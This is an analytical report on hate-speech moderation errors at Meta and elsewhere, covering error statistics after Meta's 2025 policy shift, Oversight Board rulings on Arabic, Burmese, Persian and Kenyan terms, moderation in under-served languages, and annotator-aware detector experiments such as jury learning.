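In January 2025 Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and began relying more on users to report less severe violations instead of searching for them itself. It also loosened its hate speech rules, for example by allowing claims that gay and transgender people are mentally ill. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* describes the changes as an attempt to please Donald Trump, who had threatened Mark Zuckerberg with prison.

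Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, at a time when Meta was removing millions of items a day. The estimate excludes Meta's response to mass spam attacks. It supported a policy that Meta had just adopted, so any bias could be towards overstating errors, although companies usually want to play them down.

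To reduce errors, Meta switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. The table shows what it reported afterwards. The measure that changed most is in the last column, the share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
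| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | Half as many as in the previous quarter (US only) | About 0.09% |
| Q2 2025 | Down by more than 75% since the changes began (US only) | Higher, no figure given |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | Similar rate, except during a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

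The early US figures count mistakes, so they can fall when a platform removes fewer posts, even if its error rate stays the same. If 15% of removals are mistakes, cutting removals from a million to 500,000 reduces mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50% under some policies in early 2025. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

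That objection is weaker for the later fall of more than 75% reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Unless removals in the United States also fell by three-quarters, precision there must have improved. Meta then replaced the US count with a global percentage, so nobody can follow the trend any further.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that less than one in every thousand posts on Facebook and Instagram was wrongly removed. The second figure is much lower because it is measured against all posts, which makes it close to a false-positive rate. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day.

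Trends in harmful content are harder to track. Meta described its prevalence figures as mostly steady in each report, yet the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to changes it had made under the new policy to reduce mistakes. It said later shifts came from real-world events and from retrained reviewers, who labelled samples differently. It is therefore uncertain how much of the increase people would have noticed in their feeds.

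Meta and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, disagree about whether hate speech increased after Meta's policy change. The Center studied comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), an AFP story, a Meta spokesman replies that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025.

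These claims can both be true, because abuse of a few hundred politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing an average over everything people see on Facebook. The campaigners' count would also rise if lawmakers received more comments in a turbulent year. Meta's measure has a different flaw. It counts only posts that break Meta's rules, so the kinds of posts that the company began to allow in January 2025 no longer count as hateful conduct, however often people see them.

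Comparisons with the past will soon be even harder, because Meta will use AI to help measure prevalence from its next report onwards (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). If Meta uses similar models to remove posts and to estimate how many violating posts remain, a slur that neither recognises will be missing from both enforcement and the statistics.

### Two accounts of the newer systems

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move to more advanced AI and rely less on the outside companies that supply its reviewers. According to its early results, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. None of the published results concerned hate speech, where the right answer depends much more on who is speaking and to whom.

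By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta's goal was 90% or more for some types of violation by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta says its reason is quality, not cost.

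Meta reports that in tests its new AI systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. If reviewers work at Facebook's reported precision of 91%, 910 of every 1,000 removals are right and 90 are wrong. The AI would then make about 1,001 correct removals and 78 wrong ones, raising precision modestly to about 93%. This calculation assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, but the word could also cover violations that reviewers missed.

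Several employees gave a different account to Aisha Down of the Guardian on 25 November 2026. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes Down's account of "skeleton teams" that had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the employees as saying that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

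The employees work with the systems directly, but they gave no counts. They also see the cases that go wrong and reach their desks, not the far larger number that the software handles without complaint, and they may judge the systems harshly because colleagues have just lost their jobs to them. Outside figures are also limited. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, cites Repro Uncensored, a group that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The recorded monthly count rose about sixfold, but more people may have known to contact the group, and an account can disappear for reasons unrelated to hate.

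Several public failures in autumn 2026 show that automation can make serious errors, but they aren't evidence that it misjudges hate speech. Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes on its day of action. As with #AlAqsa, Meta changed its explanation, first blaming unusually heavy activity and the next day a security system that had reacted to an AI tool reading posts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's software had translated "Flávio, future prisoner!!", a jibe at Lula's opponent, as "future president".

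Meta's test result and the employees' account could both be accurate. Suppose that nine in ten of the human reviewers' mistakes in the test were in English. If the AI made 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in every other language, it would make 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many overall. That is 13% fewer mistakes, even though the system would have become much worse for Hausa or Tagalog speakers. These figures are invented, but an average alone can't rule them out.

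### Figures that would settle the dispute

Meta could resolve most of this by publishing its error rates for hate speech in each language, counting wrongful removals and missed violations separately. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it and requires every model to meet accuracy benchmarks, but the announcement doesn't give the benchmarks. Wallace cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how they test such systems.

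A useful test would give the AI and ordinary reviewers the same random sample of posts. People who know the local dialect would label the posts without seeing either's decisions. If the labels came from reviewers who misread Yemeni Arabic, an AI trained on those reviewers' decisions would score well by repeating their mistakes.

The test wouldn't need to be enormous. If reviewers are wrong in 9% of removals, Meta would need to check about 8,800 removals by reviewers and 8,800 by the automated system in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that the system makes 13% fewer mistakes. Detecting a system that makes 50% more mistakes, the kind of failure the employees describe, would take about 770 from each. Meta removes millions of items a day, so it has enough material in most languages. Finding qualified people to check removals in small languages would be harder, and measuring missed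 violations would require a separate, larger sample of posts that stayed up.

### What European law makes platforms publish

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe how they use automated moderation and to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break those indicators down by each official language of the member states. They must also report how many people moderate in each language, along with those people's qualifications and linguistic expertise. These platforms report every six months, and since July 2025 they have had to collect the data for a common template.

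Staffing figures are the more useful half of the platforms' records because a head count is hard to misinterpret. Tonneau and colleagues used Twitter's head counts in their simulation of human review. These figures don't show how well moderators work, but a platform with almost no moderators in a language can't be giving difficult posts in that language much attention.

The accuracy figures are harder to use because the Act doesn't prescribe a formula. One platform could recheck a random sample of removals while another counted the removals its users got reversed, and the two figures would look alike but measure different things. A single figure for Spanish also combines Spain with Ecuador, where *fregar* is harmless. The Act doesn't require figures for Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic or Pashto, which had the worst problems according to the leaked documents and BSR, because they aren't official EU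 languages.

### Why appeals miss most mistakes

Meta publishes how many posts it acted on for hateful conduct, how many of those decisions users appealed and how many posts it restored. Dividing restored posts by removed posts usually gives a figure much lower than the true error rate.

In the invented example below, the platform makes the same number of mistakes in two languages, but users appeal often in language A and rarely in language B.

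| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed by mistake | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mistaken removals that users appeal | 800 | 100 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 400 | 50 |
| Posts restored | 600 | 50 |
| Restored posts as a share of removals | 6% | 0.5% |
| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 50% | 33% |
| *True share of removals that were mistakes* | *20%* | *20%* |

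By both measures based on appeals, the platform seems to do better in language B, even though 1,950 of its 2,000 mistakes there go uncorrected. In both languages, the share of appeals that succeed is higher than the share of removals that were wrong, because people who think they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. For the same reason, the leaked finding that Facebook had erred in nearly half of the appealed Arabic removals doesn't mean that half of all Arabic removals were wrong.

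Users in language B might not appeal because they can't read the rules, as in Afghanistan in 2021, or don't know what was wrong with the post. BSR had asked Meta to tell users exactly how a post broke the rules so that they could write better appeals. Meta answered that it already did so in the vast majority of cases, and in 2025 it shelved work on the rest. Users also can't appeal a penalty they don't know about. At the time of BSR's review, Meta told people when it made their account harder to find in searches, but not when it showed their posts to fewer people.

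Appeals also fail to catch mistakes when whoever decides them makes the same mistake again. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users can often contest a wrongful ban only through more AI, whereas Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. If similar models remove posts and decide the appeals, fewer posts will be restored, and the error rate calculated from appeals will fall even as mistakes become harder to correct. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding appeals solely by automated means, but it protects only users in the EU.

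BSR found that strikes from mistaken removals stay on the accounts of users who don't appeal. Users who accumulate enough of these strikes can lose the ability to post, and error rates based on appeals don't include these mistaken removals.

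## Reviewed removals and interviews with the people affected

Unlike Meta's error figures, the Oversight Board's rulings often show how a particular mistake happened, because Meta answers the Board's questions about who reviewed a post, in what order and under what instructions. The rulings don't show how common any mistake is, because the Board picks its cases from the appeals and requests it receives, partly to learn why errors occur. In the cases below, the outcome depended on the meaning of a word or phrase.

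### Reviewers who knew the language

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic insults for men seen as effeminate, such as *zamel* and *foufou*. The caption said that the author didn't encourage the use of these words and wanted to reclaim their power. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes five human reviews, all by fluent Arabic speakers:

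1. A user reported the post for nudity or sexual activity, and a moderator left it up.
2. Another user reported it as sexual solicitation, and a moderator removed it as hate speech.
3. The author appealed, and a moderator restored it.
4. Another user reported it as hate speech, and a moderator removed it again.
5. The author appealed again, and a moderator upheld the removal.

Meta's policy allowed people to use slurs about themselves in an empowering way, or to quote slurs in order to condemn them. The Board called the removal a clear error. Meta couldn't explain why three moderators had made it, because moderators don't record their reasons. One possible cause is that Meta's instructions on slurs were in English. The Board recommended translating them into the moderators' own dialects. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal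 form. The Board pointed out that employees are much less likely to notice posts that aren't in English.

The author also told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-report the account. Each report can lead to a new review, which is another chance for a mistake. If moderators wrongly remove a harmless post 5% of the time and judge independently, a post reviewed once has a 5% chance of removal, and one reviewed ten times has about a 40% chance.

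The Burmese word *ta-yote* can mean either China or Chinese people. In April 2021, two months after Myanmar's military coup, a Facebook user proposed ways to cut off the army's money. In Facebook's translation, the user wrote that "the fucking Chinese" had tortured people in Hong Kong, who then moved their banking to Britain. About half a million people saw the post and nobody reported it.

According to the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot*, software picked a shared copy of the post for a reviewer to label as training material for a classifier. The reviewer judged it to be hate speech, and Facebook deleted the copy. An automated account then found the original and sent it to two more reviewers, who agreed with the first. A fourth reviewer rejected the user's appeal. All four were on Facebook's Burmese team.

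The Board consulted two translators, one in Myanmar and one abroad, and both were sure that the word meant the Chinese state here. Facebook's hate speech rules protected people of a given nationality but not countries, so the Board overturned the removal. The reviewers may have understood the Burmese correctly and still removed the post, because an unpublished Facebook rule treated the phrase as an attack on people unless the author made clear that it meant only the government. Facebook had some reason for caution, since there were reports of rising anti-Chinese feeling and of an arson attack on a Chinese-financed factory.

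All four reviewers were applying this default, so their agreement probably added little to the first verdict. The classifier could have learned the same mistake unless Facebook corrected the first reviewer's label.

### Death to, or down with

The Persian phrase *marg bar* literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with". In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, with a caption that applied the phrase to him and his government. Another user reported the post as hate speech, but a moderator removed it under Meta's rule against violent threats.

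The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) shows how automation worsened the effects of a removal. Meta's systems barred the post's author from creating any content for seven days and from posting in groups for 30, but notified them only of the first penalty. The author appealed, and software closed the appeal before anyone had read it. Meta restored the post more than a month after it first appeared, after the Board took the case. By then the penalties had expired, and Iran's "National Day of Hijab and Chastity", a date around which critics organise protests, had passed.

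The moderator had followed Meta's internal guidance. Meta later restored the post under an exception for newsworthy content, which it had used only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022, but maintained that the post broke its rules. The Board ruled that the slogan wasn't a threat and broke no rule. It refused to declare *marg bar* harmless in general, because the same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie, who had recently survived an attempt on his life, could be a real threat. A detector that relies on the phrase alone would therefore misclassify one of these cases.

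Meta agreed to tell its reviewers that the slogan was acceptable in the context of Iranian protests. According to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025), the Board later found about 30% more Instagram posts containing the slogan than before the ruling, but no significant change in Facebook groups and pages. The increase on Instagram suggests that the ruling affected more than one post, but a before-and-after count can't separate the ruling's effect from changes in how often protesters used the slogan.

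### A ban on one meaning of "shaheed"

Meta's rules on dangerous organisations used to forbid calling anyone on its list of dangerous people *shaheed*, an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". Meta presumed that the word was always praise when used this way, and made no exception for news reports or neutral discussion. According to the Oversight Board's March 2024 advisory opinion, *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, Meta says the word probably causes more removals than any other on its platforms.

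People also use *shaheed* for soldiers, accident victims and those killed in natural disasters, and some Muslims have it as a first name or surname. The opinion gives examples of posts that the ban would remove, including a complaint about the state of a road named after someone on Meta's list. It also describes a family calling a relative *shaheed* after a terrorist attack and condemning the attackers by name. That post wouldn't break the rule, but it could be removed by mistake because the word and the attackers' names appear together.

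Removing the road complaint would be correct under Meta's rule, so it presumably wouldn't count as a mistake in the company's precision figures. A better detector would only remove such posts more reliably. The error here was in the policy, which both moderators and software enforced.

The Board recommended ending the blanket ban. It wanted Meta to remove a post that calls a listed person *shaheed* only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up.

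Some Board members dissented, noting that terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the wrongful removals to justify relaxing the rule. The Board had commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties in Gaza. But the sample included only posts still up, so it can't show how much praise for terrorists the ban had removed. Meta, which could see the removed posts, said people's use of the word hadn't changed during the crisis.

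In *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), Meta commits to the Oversight Board's approach after testing it on real posts. The company declined to publish accuracy figures by language or region, so outsiders can't measure how much the change helped Arabic speakers.

### A slur list that fell behind

In February 2025, a Facebook user commented that a statement by the Kenyan politician Rigathi Gachagua was meant for "tugeges", meaning his supporters. Meta had added the word to its slur list in January 2024, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu" (the Kikuyu are one of Kenya's ethnic groups). According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, an automated system deleted the comment and Meta gave the user a strike. A moderator then rejected the user's appeal.

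Experts told the Board that many Kenyans now use the word for anyone who follows a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity. The Board accepted that the word might have qualified as a slur around the 2022 election, but found that it no longer did by the time of this comment. After the Board asked about the word, Meta took it off the list and restored the comment, which the user had posted five months earlier. However, Kenya's national cohesion commission had warned people in June 2024 against using the word for political opponents, without classing it as hate speech.

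Meta reduced automatic removal of hate speech in most countries in January 2025 but kept it in Kenya ahead of the 2027 election. The Oversight Board found this caution understandable because ethnic violence after an earlier election killed 1,200 people. Missing a call to violence there could do great harm, but deleting ordinary political argument before an election is harmful too.

In the Oversight Board's *The Most Important Thing Was to Show That Systems Within Platforms* (2026), Angela Minayo of the free-expression group Article 19 asks Meta to have a person review some political speech before removing it. That probably wouldn't have kept this comment up, because the moderator who reviewed it followed the same list. Human review would help in such cases only if reviewers could overrule the list or report that a word's meaning had changed.

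| Word or phrase | Who first removed the post | What else software did | What else people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic slurs | A moderator | Nothing | One moderator restored the post; two more later decided against it |
| *Ta-yote* | Reviewers | Picked a copy for labelling and found the original | One reviewer rejected the appeal |
| *Marg bar* | A moderator | Restricted the account and closed the appeal | Meta staff restored the post after the Board took the case |
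| *Tugeges* | Software | Nothing | A moderator rejected the appeal |
| *Shaheed* (a policy, not one post) | Moderators and software | Applied the same ban | Meta staff later agreed to narrow it |

People made the first removal in three of the four individual cases, so these rulings are weak evidence that automation causes more mistakes than human review. They do show that reviewers working from word lists and default rules can make the same mistakes as software.

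### Could a language model do better?

In all four individual cases, the post contained clues to what the author meant. The Arabic caption stated its purpose, for example, and the Burmese sentence was about banking. A language model that reads the whole post might have avoided some of these mistakes, but one told that *tugeges* was a slur, or that *shaheed* was always praise, might well have removed the posts anyway.

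On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board invited public comments for a report on language models in moderation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). It asks how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, how well they handle languages with little training data, and how outsiders could audit them. The Board thinks the models could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations, but it also warns of bias, invented outputs, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and unreliable behaviour in a crisis.

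The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may see evidence that outside researchers can't. The usefulness of its report will depend partly on how much of that evidence it can publish. Explanations written by a model could fill the gap left by moderators who don't record their reasons, but they would need checking, because a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for the decision.

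### A thousand restricted posts about Palestine

For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Human Rights Watch collected many cases instead of investigating a few in detail. It reviewed 1,050 removals and other restrictions on Facebook and Instagram, of which 1,049 involved peaceful content supporting Palestine and one involved content supporting Israel. The cases came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English. They date from October and November 2023, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. People had submitted them to Human Rights Watch, according to Huggins in *Meta ‘effectively bans’ endorsement of Palestine*.

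Human Rights Watch's collection is good evidence of the kinds of peaceful posts that Meta restricted, and it sets a minimum for their number. The split of 1,049 to 1 doesn't show how much more often Meta restricted one side. People who posted in support of Palestine may have been more likely to know the organisation, trust it and write to it, and they may also have posted far more. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall pattern.

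Most of the posts were in English, so weak Arabic detection can't explain most of these cases. Rules that apply in every language, such as Meta's ban on praising listed organisations, could explain more of them. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *HRW investigative report finds systemic censorship of Palestine content*, Human Rights Watch blames flawed policies, excessive reliance on automated tools and undue government influence. Telling these causes apart would require Meta's records for each post. BSR's finding of no intentional bias in May 2021 doesn't settle what happened in 2023.

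### Moderators who can't read the post

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Its researchers interviewed users, moderators, activists and company staff, ran focus groups, and surveyed more than 560 frequent social media users. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compare the results in *Content Moderation in the Global South*.

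Moderators described long hours reviewing disturbing material, low pay and little psychological support. Companies often gave people from one country posts from the whole region, including dialects they didn't speak. Some moderators reviewed English posts from anywhere in the world, whether or not they knew the local context. Elswah and colleagues say that this mismatch causes many errors. The interviews make that plausible, but they can't show how many removals were wrong or whether moderators who knew the dialect and local context made fewer errors.

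Bereket Tsegay, a former TikTok moderator who spoke Amharic, worked at the company's Kenya hub and reviewed videos in languages he didn't understand, such as Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) retells his account from the Christian Science Monitor. Chamisa founded a company that sells moderation tools for African languages, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. If Tsegay's account is accurate, a group that organised enough reports could have decided what he removed.

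JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead assigns moderators posts in their native language. Its users seemed much more satisfied, though Elswah and colleagues question whether a global platform could do this at scale. TikTok adapts some of its cultural rules to each region, which can make it harder for users to challenge local norms that violate their rights.

Many users worried both about hate speech that stayed up and about losing harmless posts. Tamil and Quechua speakers were more likely than the others to believe that companies wanted to silence them. Their belief is evidence of mistrust, but it doesn't establish the companies' motives. Users usually can't tell whether a post disappeared because of a classifier, a moderator's mistake or a campaign of false reports. Chamisa describes a Kenyan creator, Jackson Busolo, who posted about politics in Swahili and found one morning that his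 TikTok account was gone. TikTok later restored it, but he never learned why it was removed or restored.

### What developers see go wrong

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who build language tools or detect harmful content in the same four languages. They included academics, start-up founders and people who had worked on safety at Meta, TikTok or OpenAI. The interviewees' examples show how errors enter a detector well before anyone sets a threshold.

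Some errors come from how the software prepares text. Many systems first reduce words to their roots, so that "beautiful" and "beautify" both become "beauty". A Tamil researcher said that such tools wrongly reduced a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a root meaning "sprout". The detector then missed the abuse. The stretched spelling *aammaa* can be an enthusiastic "yes" or a distorted form of "mother" in a gendered insult, and software that converts both to the same standard word removes the difference.

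Labelling causes other errors. Some Indians use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka, and one team learned to label it correctly by working with activists and survivors of harassment. The same team said that male gig workers would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who had received such messages recognised them as part of a pattern of harassment. A practitioner who had worked at Meta said that models learn from Western news to associate "Allahu Akbar" with terrorism, although people also say it in everyday joy and sorrow.

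Hateful vocabulary also changes faster than the data used to detect it. A Tanzanian professor said that people used the word *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred during Kenya's 2007–08 election crisis, but by 2022 had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), the title of a popular song. A filter based on the older vocabulary would miss the new usage, and adding the song title would flag posts by its fans. Researchers could study such shifts with access to platforms' posts, but several companies have restricted that access.

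Developers are well placed to explain why their tools fail, and one Quechua linguist reported large improvements from software that splits words according to the language's grammar. But the interviews don't measure how much each problem contributes to errors, and many of the examples concern older multilingual models. Shahid and colleagues trace the failures to colonial history and to companies' lack of interest in less profitable markets. Former employees' accounts support the claim about companies' priorities, but they are weaker evidence of why executives made particular decisions.

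### Where detection meets counter-speech

Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, combined interviews with a test of detectors in Amharic and Afan Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. Two people labelled 951 political posts from Facebook, X and TikTok. Chala tested the detectors on the 838 posts that could be classed as either hate or not hate.

Perspective supported neither Amharic nor Afan Oromo. On English translations, it found only 52 of 502 hateful posts but flagged no harmless ones. A model trained on *AfriHate*'s Amharic tweets caught 64% of the hateful posts in Amharic and 17% of those in Afan Oromo. Chala attributes the drop to scarce data. The model had no Oromo training examples, so the result is another failure of cross-lingual transfer. *AfriHate* also contains Oromo tweets, and a model trained on those might have done better.

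Chala concludes that the detectors mainly miss hate and that wrongful flags are comparatively rare. This is true of the raw counts, but about 70% of the Amharic posts were hateful, which left few harmless posts to flag wrongly. The *AfriHate* model wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 harmless Amharic posts (14%), and a second Amharic model flagged 29 (21%). Hate is so much rarer in an ordinary feed that most flags would be mistaken even if the models wrongly flagged a far smaller share of harmless posts.

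Counter-speech (posts that challenge or correct hate) made up 17 of the first model's 20 false positives and 20 of the second's 29. Chala adds that the second model flagged counter-speech almost as often as hate. It could therefore identify what an argument was about, but not reliably which side a post was on.

The 20 fact-checkers and counter-speakers whom Chala interviewed described the same problem on real platforms. Henok, who runs a TikTok fact-checking page, said that moderation appears to react to sensitive words regardless of why someone used them. Participants also said that rival groups reported each other's posts, so that a post that was doing well would suddenly attract many reports. They believed that platforms couldn't distinguish these from honest reports. Chala deliberately included people from opposing political camps, so this complaint doesn't come from only one side. But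 none of the participants could see the platforms' records, so they couldn't confirm why a particular post had disappeared.

### Changing the spelling, or saying nothing

People who expect wrongful removals change how they write. Users in the four-language study replaced letters, used emojis, avoided certain words or added unrelated material to a post, tactics often called algospeak. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they found that platforms often didn't moderate Quechua. This gave them more freedom, but abuse in Quechua presumably stayed up too.

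Algospeak makes detection harder. A platform will miss abusers who use the new spellings unless it learns them, but learning them may lead it to remove harmless posts by people who used those spellings to avoid mistaken removal.

Ethiopian participants in Chala's study paraphrased hateful posts instead of quoting them, which can make a rebuttal less clear. Meron, a volunteer fact-checker during the war in Tigray, sometimes avoided a phrase even when she needed to discuss it, because she expected the system to penalize the post. Self-censorship like this doesn't appear in any platform's error rate, since there is no post to remove. It also depends on what people believe about moderation, so better software might do little to reduce it until users noticed the improvement.

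The same people described harm from hate that stayed up. The volunteers report abuse, translate platform rules and answer false claims, mostly unpaid and without the psychological support that a moderator's employer might provide. Senait, who organises a fact-checking campaign, said that she loses time, sleep and sometimes peace of mind because of it. Chala also recalled Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor whom attackers killed after Facebook posts had targeted him and exposed his personal details. His case led to a lawsuit in Kenya and shows how serious a missed post can be, but it doesn't establish how often online hate leads to violence or whether removing the posts would have saved him.

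## Experiments on reducing the errors

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but makes it miss more hate, so a useful remedy has to lower one error without raising the other by as much. Many experiments don't show whether a remedy does this, because they report one combined score for both errors.

### One output for each annotator

Majority labels can contradict each other. If one panel calls a phrase hateful and another panel accepts the same phrase in a different post, a detector has to learn both answers, even if every annotator was consistent. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, therefore trained a model to predict each annotator's answer separately. They used 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts, about three to a post. The model works in four steps:

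1. BERT turns a post into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content.
2. Eighteen small output layers, one for each annotator, use those numbers to predict whether that person would call the post hateful.
3. In training, the error on a post counts only the annotators who labelled it. Every label adjusts the shared part of the model, so the output for someone who labelled few posts benefits from everyone else's work.
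4. For a new post, the 18 outputs vote and the majority decides.

The new model had higher precision than the same BERT model trained on majority labels (59.0% versus 49.5%) but lower recall (60.0% versus 68.8%). The two models classified 1,945 posts differently. The new model avoided about 1,130 of the majority-label model's false positives but made about 240 new ones. It also missed about 430 hateful posts that the majority-label model had caught, and caught about 150 that the other had missed. It therefore made about three fewer false positives for each additional hateful post it missed.

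The new model gained precision but lost recall. That may be a good trade, but raising the old model's threshold would also have exchanged recall for precision, and the comparison used only one setting of each model. The F-score rose by about two points, so the real improvement was probably modest. The new model no longer flagged "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", which most annotators had thought harmless, but it missed "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which all of them had called hateful.

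The separate outputs are more clearly useful for showing when the model is uncertain. Davani and colleagues measured uncertainty by multiplying the share of outputs voting "hate" by the share voting "not hate", which gives 0.25 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The average was 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. For false positives it was 0.199, roughly the value for a vote of 13 to 5. A platform could send posts with such close votes to a reviewer instead of deleting them. This would do less to find missed hate, because the model's uncertainty was low for many of the hateful posts it missed. On HateXplain, a similar design also had lower confidence when it was wrong, though it did worse on disputed posts.

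Outputs for individual annotators also work badly when some annotators have labelled very few posts. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead sorts annotators who tend to agree into a few groups and trains one output per group. It measures agreement by calculating kappa for each pair of annotators on the posts both have labelled. Across 13 hate speech datasets, 12 of them in African languages or Moroccan Arabic, the average macro-F1 was 73.9, compared with 61.2 for majority labels.

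That gap probably overstates the improvement. The majority-label model scored 21.0 in isiZulu and 47.4 in English, about what it would have scored by giving every post the same label, so its training had probably failed in those languages. Without them, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to about 6. In seven of the datasets, each annotator had labelled every post and so formed a separate group, which means the results there don't test the effect of grouping. Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether the gains came from fewer false positives or less missed hate.

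### Choosing a jury

Taking a vote across all the outputs still lets the largest group of annotators decide the result. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the operator choose which raters' predicted votes count. In their data, five people had rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their gender, race and politics. The model predicts someone's rating of a new comment from that person's earlier ratings and those of similar people, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like.

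The operator then describes the people who should fill the jury's seats, usually 12. The software randomly picks raters who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times and reports the score of the median jury. A score of 1 or more, meaning at least "slightly toxic", counts as toxic.

Suppose the model predicts that Black jurors would rate a friendly use of a reclaimed slur 0.6 on average and other jurors would rate it 1.3. For a coded insult against Black people, it predicts average ratings of 1.6 from Black jurors and 0.7 from the others. A jury of two Black jurors and ten others would give the friendly comment an average rating of (2 × 0.6 + 10 × 1.3) / 12, or 1.18.

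| Jury | Friendly use of a slur | Coded insult |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Black jurors, 10 others | 1.18, toxic | 0.85, not toxic |
| 6 Black jurors, 6 others | 0.95, not toxic | 1.15, toxic |

Changing the jury corrects both the false positive on the friendly comment and the missed insult. No threshold could correct both errors with the first jury, because that jury scores the friendly comment higher than the insult. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. For the friendly comment, that change is four seats, since a jury with five Black members would still score it just above 1.

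The invented example assumes that Black jurors largely agree and are right about both comments. But the annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* often disagreed about slurs their own communities had reclaimed. Gordon and colleagues allow for such disagreement by modelling individual raters instead of one typical member of each group, and by showing how many of the 100 juries would have ruled differently.

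The jury model predicted raters' judgments better than a standard model trained on combined labels. Its average error was 0.65 points for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the standard model. The team then asked 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries, and could use the designs of 16. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, and the juries changed 13.6% of the standard model's verdicts. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed.

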